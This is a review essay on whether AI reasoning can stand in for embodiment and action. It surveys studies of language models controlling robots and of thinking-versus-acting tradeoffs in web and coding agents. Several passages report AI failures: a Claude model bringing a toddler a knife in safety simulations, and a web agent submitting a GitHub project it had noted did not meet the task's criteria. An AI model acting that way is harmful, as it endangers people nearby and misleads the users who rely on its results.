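Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with an equal number of tokens of other material. The model trained on text and raw video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model. The one trained on text and captioned pictures did slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to the unusual wording of captions. Adding a mixture of video, captioned pictures and recordings of movement, including robot navigation, also made predictions slightly worse. These results measure only text prediction,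 so they don't settle how robot data affects reasoning.

Adding robot data carelessly can damage a model's existing abilities. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a vision-language model on robot movements overwrote what it had learned about how pictures and words relate. The paper calls this "spurious forgetting" because some further training on pictures and text restored much of the ability. The order of training seems to have caused the damage, since Tong and colleagues mixed all their data together from the start and saw little harm.

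Adding a huge amount of perceptual data improved the models' spatial reasoning but left most of their other reasoning unchanged. If general reasoning depended heavily on perceiving the physical world, it should have improved across the board. However, the models were small by current standards, and the spatial advantage was still growing with model size. They also received perceptual data without acting, and many defenders of the embodiment claim think that acting is what matters.

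### A child's eyes and a library

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and a co-author of *Beyond Language Modeling*, argues that text contains too little data to produce human-level intelligence. In talks in 2025, he compared a language model with a four-year-old child.

- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and each carries roughly 1 byte per second. That makes about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.
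- A large language model trains on about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. A person reading 270 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to get through it.

By a rough estimate, a child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years as a language model gets from most of the text on the public internet. In 2024, LeCun assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes per second, compared the child with a smaller language model, and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times more data.

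One objection is that most of what reaches the eyes is redundant. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives about 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them. LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy, because it finds structure by predicting one part of the data from another, which is impossible with pure noise. This is correct, but it also means that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Television static would send as many bytes through the optic nerve as a kitchen would. Tong and colleagues found that vision needs much more data than language as models grow, which suggests that a model learns less from a byte of video than from a byte of text.

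People born blind are also a problem for the argument, because they learn to reason without any input from the optic nerves. But they receive plenty of data through touch and hearing, so they don't show that language alone would be enough.

The other main reply is that text records what other people have done and seen. A cookbook's advice to keep the flame low may sum up what cooks learned from ruining hundreds of sauces. Libraries also contain the results of surgery and of measuring the speed of light, which no four-year-old has done. The mathematics of causation requires that somebody intervene, but it doesn't have to be the learner.

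People seldom write down what everyone can see, so text is richer in rare and hard-won results than in common knowledge. A child's experience has the opposite bias, which is a good reason to train models on both. LeCun's comparison supports giving a model a lot of video, but it doesn't show that the model needs a body, because a camera could supply the same bytes.

### Learning from consequences

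David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the larger gap is in action, and that a system that only imitates people will struggle to discover what people don't know. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got from spirits to Newton by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas.

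Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn mostly from their own experience over months or years and get their rewards from measured results. For example, a health assistant would learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's chatbots learn from whether a rater likes their advice. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more, while a proof-checking program checked which steps were valid.

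This is a strong argument that acting helps a system acquire ability, but AlphaProof has no body. It acts digitally, and the proof checker returns a reliable result in a fraction of a second. Physical experience comes far more slowly. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (Chen, 2026) cites a robot system that needed more than 580,000 real attempts to learn to grasp objects by sight. Silver and Sutton's approach should therefore advance fastest where a computer can check the result, and more slowly in physical tasks such as kitchen work.

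Learned world models might reduce the need for physical practice. These networks predict what an agent will observe after taking an action, so the agent can test plans without carrying them out. Tong and colleagues built one for robot navigation. It takes four camera frames and a movement written as text, such as a distance and an angle, and generates the view the robot should see next. To plan a route, it samples possible routes, predicts the view at the end of each, and favours those whose final view looks most like the goal.

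They then tested where this ability comes from. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another test, with the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, reducing navigation data to as little as 1 percent of the mixture hardly hurt performance. The model could learn most of what it needed from the general data, such as how the view of a room changes as a camera moves through it. It needed the navigation recordings mainly to learn what each command does.

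V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, was trained in a similar way, first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories it had no data from. Dreamer 4, published by Google DeepMind the same year, learned to play the computer game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. It practised only inside its own world model and still mined diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a row, although it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

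A world model can still be wrong about anything its data never covered. If nobody has recorded what happens when a robot whisks too fast, the model's prediction will be a guess, and an agent that practises inside the model will learn to rely on that guess.

### Data from bodies and having a body

Nearly all the data in these experiments came from people with bodies, who wrote the text, carried the cameras and pointed them at things that mattered to them. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, report that a model trained only on text and images steered a small robot to a toy penguin in four of five trials, and say that this challenges the view that such intelligence requires a body. The result is evidence that the model did not need a body of its own, but it doesn't show whether the model could have learned the same things without data from people who had bodies.

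The value of robot data should be kept separate from the value of having a body, because a network that trains on robot recordings never moves anything during training. Chen distinguishes ability that comes from recorded experience, ability that comes from acting and getting feedback, and ability that depends on the physical properties of a particular body. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, holds that skills come from active exploration "rather than passive data ingestion". Comparing a model trained on text with one trained on text and video cannot test this claim, because both learn passively.

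A better test would give two learners the same data and let only one of them act, as Held and Hein did with their kittens. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted that experiment to Atari video games. One program learned by playing, while a second, identical program learned from the first one's games. The passive program usually played much worse, even though it had seen the same screens, moves and scores. Letting it learn from some games of its own closed much of the gap. A likely reason is that a learner that acts sees the results of its own mistakes, while a passive one can stay wrong about moves the other player never makes.

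This experiment compares acting with watching, but it can't show whether acting through a physical body differs from acting through a digital channel, because neither program had a body. Robots that learn in simulation come closer to testing that. Chen describes ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose controller learned in a physics simulator and could then make the real machine walk, run and get up after a fall. The controller learned by acting with a simulated body, but the engineers had built part of the simulator from measurements of the real robot's motors, so even this training relied on data from a physical body.

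## Experiments that put language models in control of robots

Researchers can connect a trained language model to a robot and change one part at a time, either by putting a better model in charge of the same robot or by giving the same model a different way to control it. These experiments come closer than any study of children or animals to varying mind and body separately. Most of the models are general-purpose language models that accept images and have had no special training in robotics, so the results also bear on whether a system that reasons well will work out how to act.

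### Four ways to control a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested twelve models. The simplest robots were three simulated toys: a pendulum to balance, a hopper to keep moving, and a pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, which the researchers invented so that no model could have been trained on it. The others were simulations of a four-legged robot with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1), and a seven-joint arm in a kitchen. The researchers also tried some models on a real Go2.

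The models controlled these robots in up to four ways:

- **Direct control.** The model chooses every small action itself, such as how hard a motor turns or where the gripper moves next.
- **Code control.** The model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into actions, and the program runs the robot.
- **Policy control.** The model works through a pretrained policy, a separate network that has already learned to move the robot. It gives the policy commands such as "walk forward", or checks the movements that the policy proposes.
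- **Reinforcement learning.** The model designs the training for a new policy, runs it, and then uses the result.

Berman and colleagues ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and task, and 200 for the main arm tests (40 tasks, five times each). They put the results on a common scale and averaged them into one composite score. The composite excludes navigation with the four-legged robot, which has its own score out of 100.

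A slow model would fail many of these tests simply because the robot would fall over before the model chose an action. The researchers paused the simulation between actions for the toys and the legged robots to test what models could do if they responded at once. They did not pause it for the arm, which can hold still between commands.

### Better models on the same robots

The composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, with the same robots and the same ways of controlling them. The robots could therefore do a good deal more than the older models had made them do.

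On the toys, much of the newer models' improvement came from learning between attempts. Older and newer models did about equally well on their first try at the pendulum or TwinFlipper, but newer ones gained more from seeing what had gone wrong. Mythos Preview was an exception, as it was often good at the pendulum from the start. The legged robots were harder. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor, although newer ones could balance it for longer once it was standing. Opus 4.6 never got the four-legged robot to stand in tests where it sometimes started on its back. The simulation waited for the models to respond, so faster responses alone would not have fixed these failures.

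Newer models differ from older ones in more than reasoning. When Berman and colleagues let the models think for longer before acting, most did no better and some did worse. But GPT-5.4 did better on the legged robots, and Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40.2 on a low thinking setting to 54.1 on the highest. The researchers attribute most of the progress between generations to other skills, such as better vision and a better grasp of three-dimensional space. Thinking for longer does little to help a model that has misread a camera image. Still, reading the image correctly is part of drawing conclusions from the available information, so this progress counts as better reasoning in a broad sense.

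In one example on the real Go2 robot, Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead, noted that it was to the left of a crosshair on the camera image, and concluded that the way was clear. But the bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### Better controls for the same model

When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of its tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. A model had to find the plate in the image, move the gripper to it, line the gripper up, grasp the plate, carry it and put it down. Newer models got further through these steps before something went wrong. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and corrections.

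The same models did far better when they worked with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. Similarly, models that struggled to control the four-legged robot's joints could steer it around simple courses when given a ready-made walking policy. But even Mythos Preview scored only 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models did worst when they had to keep track of where they were or plan a long route.

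The arm and the kitchen were the same with and without MolmoAct, so poor hardware cannot explain the failures under direct control. MolmoAct is a second controller, with movement skills learned in its own training. The jump in success shows how much those skills matter, and that the language models' general knowledge had not supplied them.

A smaller change gives clearer evidence about the interface. The researchers let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 percent. A compass reading also helped every model steer the four-legged robot. A perfect reasoner could often have worked out the robot's heading from its earlier turns and images, so the compass partly replaced reasoning that the models did badly. Depth maps, which show the distance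 to everything in view, made little difference, perhaps because the useful information was harder to pick out.

### Eighty-three decisions a second

Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would need to make about 83 decisions a second to control a legged robot's joints in real time. Without extended thinking, current models make between 0.2 and 0.4, so they would have to become roughly 200 to 400 times faster. With extended thinking on a high setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra had the same trouble. It lasted five seconds when it controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

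A model can get around the delay by reasoning in advance and writing a program to control the robot. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote similarly good programs, although they were far behind when they controlled the motors directly. A program reacts without waiting for the model, so a few slow decisions by the model can replace hundreds of fast ones. This works only to the extent that the model can foresee the conditions the program will face.

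### Why a supervisor can make a good policy worse

On the 40 standard kitchen tasks, every language model that supervised MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Suppose that 95 out of 100 proposed movements are good, and that a supervisor rejects four of the five bad ones but also a tenth of the good ones, which is nine or ten. Its replacements will often be clumsy, as the results under direct control suggest, so the arm may well perform worse than it would without a supervisor. A supervisor is useful only if it intervenes at the right times and replaces the movements it rejects with better ones.

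MolmoAct lost little of its performance when the best models supervised it, but most of it when the earliest models did. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, was a worse supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

Supervision is more valuable when the policy can't handle a task on its own. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as they had on familiar tasks, apparently without detecting that it was failing. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted fewer and did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share of the tasks. There were only 36 trials per model, but it makes sense that general reasoning would add the most where trained skill is lacking.

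### A robot dog and a beach ball

Before a robot can do anything, someone has to connect to it and program it, which is mostly digital work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a language model helps with this. In August 2025, eight of the company's researchers, none experienced with robots, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handset. The team then had to connect a computer to the robot, read its camera and laser scanner, write a program to steer it, and make it find and return the ball on its own.

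The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, because the instructions online were partly wrong. The team without Claude gave up too early on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. That team was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, but the other team's program was easier to use because it showed live video. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't show precisely how much Claude helped.

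At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks without people. *Project Fetch*, the report on the second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), describes how the newer Opus 4.7 did them alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four programming tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
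| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but could not control well enough where it went. The teams' own programs had failed at the same stage. People using the handset could, with some practice, nudge the ball home by watching where it rolled after each push and adjusting the next. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and supporting software.

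The time comparison therefore covers the digital part of the job. Opus 4.7 connected to the robot and programmed it about 19 times faster than the better team, but this speed did not carry over to pushing a ball in a straight line.

A drone project had a similar outcome. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* asked 15 models to write software that would let a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, split the job into five parts and compared each model's software with software its staff had developed with the help of coding agents. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's software on four of the five parts, though on average it did so on only three. It could not turn video of the office into an accurate three-dimensional map. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the staff's version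 did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The five parts are complements, so good tracking was of little use when the drone could not reach the right room.

### Passing the butter

Most comparisons between people and robots change the body along with the mind. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having people and language models control the same robot with the same commands. The robot was a small wheeled platform with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The person or model in control could make it drive a certain distance, turn, take a photograph or go to a point on a map, and could exchange messages with people in the office. The robot's own software controlled the motors.

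The researchers divided the job of delivering butter into five tasks, added a sixth that combined them, and ran each one five times per model. Three people did the same tasks from a computer, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best overall) | Best model on this task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
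| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 95% |

The people had no better sensors, wheels or commands than the models, so the gap between 40 and 95 percent must come from how each used them. If anything, the interface favoured the models, since the researchers designed it for them. The test also required little speed and no manual skill, so the models' slow responses and lack of movement training mattered much less than they did with the legged robots.

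The models failed at things that people would hardly think of as reasoning. Asked to reach the kitchen in stages, they kept choosing points on a straight line towards it, regardless of walls. Claude Opus 4.1 got there in three of five attempts, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because failed moves had made the robot drift around a corner. In another task, Claude correctly identified the bag likely to hold the butter, turned to get a better look, overshot, and got lost. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Extra training for robots had not fixed these problems in Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which averaged only 27 percent.

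With five trials per task and three human operators, the individual percentages are rough, but a gap of 55 points is too large to be due to chance. Some of the social failures are more doubtful, because the models had instructions to ask questions only when necessary as the office was busy, which may have discouraged them from checking where someone was. The models also date from 2025, and later ones control robots much better.

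Butter-Bench is good evidence for the reasoning claim as it applies to using an ability, because people controlling a robot with no arms did nearly everything right. It is less informative about acquiring an ability. The people had walked around buildings and handed things to each other all their lives, and the experiment cannot show whether they could have steered the robot so well without that experience.

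### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five iterations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Results on more ordinary tasks were mixed. Huxiu reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. On other real arms, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra could do some basic tasks without training, but knocked things over and had trouble with precise or continuous movements.

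Some of this weakness came from the software between the model and the robot. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, kept the same model and made a series of improvements to only that software. Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 42 kinds of task. It used camera images to choose where each gripper should go, and conventional software planned the path.

| Change, added to those above it | Score out of 100 |
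|---|---|
| Original software | 29.7 |
| Keep every image from the attempt, not just the latest | 34.7 |
| Stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds so the model can look again | 38.0 |
| Report how far the gripper has closed and how hard it is pressing | 39.8 |
| Add estimates of depth, which another network makes from the camera images | 42.4 |
| Let the model run code to calculate positions, and remove the limit on its decisions | 50.3 |

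The smaller steps could be partly chance, since the researchers tested each version on only 111 attempts. The overall gain of about 20 points is much less likely to be chance, and it came without any change to the model or the arms. Some improvements gave the model more feedback, for example by letting it stop and look again. The last two added no new sensors. The depth estimates came from images that Astra could already see, and were often wrong by tens of centimetres, but they mostly showed correctly which things were nearer. Together with the gripper readings, they reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 47 to 16 in 42 attempts. The code also used the existing images, mostly to convert a point in the picture into a position in space. Better use of the same observations therefore improved the robot's actions, as the reasoning claim predicts, although some of the final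 gain came from allowing more decisions.

More thinking by the model itself was less useful. With the version that scored 38.0 on medium thinking, Astra scored 33.3 on low and 37.4 on high. A better plan wasn't always enough. In one task, the robot had to flip a tile and add it to a row. After seeing a successful example, Astra learned to pass the tile from one arm to the other, which it had never done before. But it knocked over the row with the last push and scored zero.

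An interface can also leave out information a model needs. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on an object-selection test when it steered the arms from camera images, but in only 25 percent on an easier test when it had to choose from a menu of preset movements described in text. Higher-level commands had helped greatly in Berman and colleagues' experiments, where a well-trained policy carried them out. Preset movements can't adjust to the scene as that policy could.

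According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models took a simulated robotics test called RoboColiseum in October 2026. They beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble, so it was already capable of the necessary movement. When the testers stopped telling a model how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and its average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Deciding more often made up for only part of the lost feedback.

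Progress since then has been fast but uneven. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated G1 humanoid. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

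The contrast is a little like the one Moravec described, since the models could find a checkmate more easily than they could pick up a shirt. However, the divide is not simply between thinking and moving, because every model walked the humanoid to its goal in every navigation attempt. The models still had trouble grasping awkward objects and fitting them into tight spaces.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots across many tests. By late November, general language models held the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five tests that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots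 remain unsolved.

### Robots as tools

Four days after Astra's release, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that language models may soon use robots the way they already use calculators and web browsers. Until recently, many researchers thought such models could make high-level plans but were too slow and too poor at understanding space and causes to control a robot fully. Isola thinks these limitations are beginning to disappear.

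If so, the largest change might be in how quickly robots become intelligent, rather than in how skilled any one of them is. Companies now usually fit each type of robot with its own model, which takes a lot of engineering. A general model could instead run in a data centre and operate any connected robot whose software let it read the sensors and command the motors. An improvement to the model would then reach all of those robots at once.

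Isola names three limits of using language models to control robots. First, commands arrive late because the models are slow and internet connections add delay. Second, the models may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Third, when Isola was writing in September, robots controlled by language models still performed far worse than dedicated systems. Isola suspects the first two limits can be overcome.

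The third limit has weakened fastest, at least on the tests in Playground's ranking. Delay matters little for a robot arm that can wait, but as long as models take seconds to answer, a legged robot will need a fast program or policy to keep it upright.

Reliability may take longer. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, each presented both as a text description and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly when given the text, but they often misunderstood what was around them when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use.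 But a model controlling a robot has to notice the toddler and the knife itself, whereas a text description already points them out.

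## Experiments that trade thinking time against actions

When Berman and colleagues connected models to robots, longer thinking did little for most of the models, while better feedback helped a lot. To measure how much thinking can replace a given amount of acting, researchers need a system that can use the same budget for either. They have mostly used software agents, because they can count every token an agent writes and reset a website or program after each attempt.

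### Longer thoughts or more clicks

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It tests Gemma 3 12B, a small language model from Google, as an agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites that include working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. At each step, the agent saw a page and could click, type, scroll, go back or give its answer. It could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six.

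A little thinking was clearly worthwhile. The agent completed 14.8 percent of 62 test tasks when it chose each action immediately, and 23.8 percent when it first wrote down some reasoning. A more elaborate prompt, which told it to summarise the page, list subtasks and verify its work, gave no further improvement. The researchers then tried three ways of spending more tokens:

- **Thinking longer.** They told the agent to wait and think again, up to four times before each action.
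- **Comparing options.** The agent proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one.
- **Acting longer.** When the agent announced that it had finished, they told it to look at the page again and either confirm its answer or carry on.

Letting the agent act longer raised its success rate to about 28 percent. With longer thinking, the rate levelled off at about 26 percent, and comparing options used the most tokens for the least improvement. When the agent had to think again before an action, it revised its decision only 15 percent of the time, usually only to reorder the subtasks. When it had to check a finished task, it revised its decision about 25 percent of the time. In one case, the check revealed that the page displayed the right address but the task was to *change* it.

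Shen and colleagues correctly explain that thinking only reorganises information the agent already has, while another step can bring in new information. But the measured advantage was only two percentage points on 62 tasks, which is little more than one task. The instruction to check again also told the agent to think, so the comparison does not completely separate thinking from acting. After too many checks, the agent became confused and replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

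### Training an agent to explore

Prompts can make an agent continue after it would otherwise stop, but the agent doesn't learn from them when to explore during a task. Shen and colleagues therefore had the agent attempt many tasks and trained it to imitate its successful attempts. The main choice was how many steps to allow per attempt.

With a limit of five steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and often gave up even when it had plenty of steps left. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly because successful attempts also contained many useless steps. At first it learned to go back or click random links, as if these had caused the success. Starting with a limit of 10 steps and raising it to 20 and then 30 solved this, because the agent learned basic skills before it learned to explore. Raising the limit by one step at a time worked less well.

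The researchers then trained agents on a much larger scale and tested them on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

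Allowing an agent more steps did not by itself improve its performance. On WebVoyager, the agent trained with a 30-step limit from the start did worse than the untrained model because it drifted into aimless exploration. The agent trained with a gradually increasing limit learned to take more steps and write less reasoning before each one, although nothing in the training rewarded shorter reasoning. This balance between thinking and acting worked better than the one it started with.

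The best balance varied from site to site. On a recipe site, which required looking through many pages, gradual training raised the agent's success rate from 26 to 57 percent. When asked for the baking temperature of a well-reviewed apple pie, the agent gave up on one recipe because of a pop-up, found no temperature in the next, and went back to the list for a third. On Amazon and GitHub, an agent trained with only 10 steps did much better than the gradually trained one, with 74 percent against 48 on Amazon and 71 against 45 on GitHub. Shen and colleagues suggest that the original model already knew these sites well, so searching elsewhere mostly distracted it. That explanation fits GitHub better than Amazon, where the untrained model had completed only 32 percent of tasks.

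Some failures came from too little thinking. In one task, the agent had to find a GitHub project from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted that it did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Using a stronger model also helped more than any division of the budget. Claude 3.7, a much larger model of the time, completed about 84 percent of WebVoyager tasks. Acting may therefore be better than thinking mainly for a weak reasoner, which gains little from extra thinking.

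### Predicting the result instead of checking it

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that had to fix real faults in software. An agent could read the code, change it and run tests, or it could predict what would happen and skip the test. The researchers call it overthinking when an agent relies too much on such predictions and fails to get feedback or use it. They looked for three signs:

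- The agent keeps planning but does very little.
- It issues several actions at once, each of which depends on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- It stops because it predicts that the problem is solved or hopeless, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 attempts by 19 models, without being told which attempts had succeeded, and scored each from 0 (the agent regularly waited for feedback) to 10 (the agent ignored feedback completely). Four human experts scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's.

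Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer faults. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. These figures don't establish that overthinking causes failure, because smaller models also had higher scores, and a small model is likely to fail more often however it divides its time. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models rely on their own reasoning because they do not understand the feedback.

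The name "overthinking" is slightly misleading, because the score measures whether an agent checks its beliefs, and an agent can think for a long time and still check them. When OpenAI's o1 model had a larger allowance for reasoning, its average overthinking score fell from 2.77 to 2.43.

In the experiment, o1 fixed 21.0 percent of the faults for $400 with low reasoning effort and 29.1 percent for $1,400 with high effort. The researchers also ran the low-effort version two or three times and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

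| Use of the money | Total cost | Faults fixed | Gain per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | $400 | 21.0% | |
| One attempt, high effort | $1,400 | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Best of two attempts, low effort | $800 | 27.3% | 1.6 points |
| Best of three attempts, low effort | $1,200 | 30.3% | 0.8 points for the third attempt |

The first $400 spent on another attempt therefore improved results about twice as much per dollar as longer thinking did, but the next $400 improved them about as much per dollar as longer thinking. The totals are exact multiples of $400, so they seem to leave out the cost of the model that scored the attempts. Including it would reduce the advantage of extra attempts.

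This method depends on being able to discard a failed attempt. A programmer can easily restore the original code, but a cook who makes three sauces and serves the best one has used three sets of eggs. Extra attempts at physical work would use more resources, so thinking longer before the first attempt would be more worthwhile.

Changing how o1 issued commands helped more than either. When it could use a built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its success rate on high effort rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains all of the improvement, since it raised o1's score on another test only from 36 to 41 percent.

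### Games in which only actions count

The web and software experiments penalize both thinking and acting, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, penalizes only acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game changes only when the player acts, and reasoning does not count as an action.

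The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked those who finished by how many actions they took and used the middle person's count (the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers was even) as the human baseline, *h*. An agent that finishes the level in *a* actions scores

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 would score 1 percent. In practice, the foundation stops an agent after five times the typical human number. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what earlier levels taught.

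An agent can save actions by thinking, but it must still use some to discover the rules, just as the cook with 1,024 jars of cream still needed ten tests. An agent that reasons better therefore wastes fewer moves. The agents are not told how the test is scored, so they are not trying to save actions.

The foundation says that people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public games.

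Official scores have risen very quickly, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, while in the adapted set-up the developer's software also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading models at launch, March | 0.1 to 0.5% | |
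| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures come secondhand from Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

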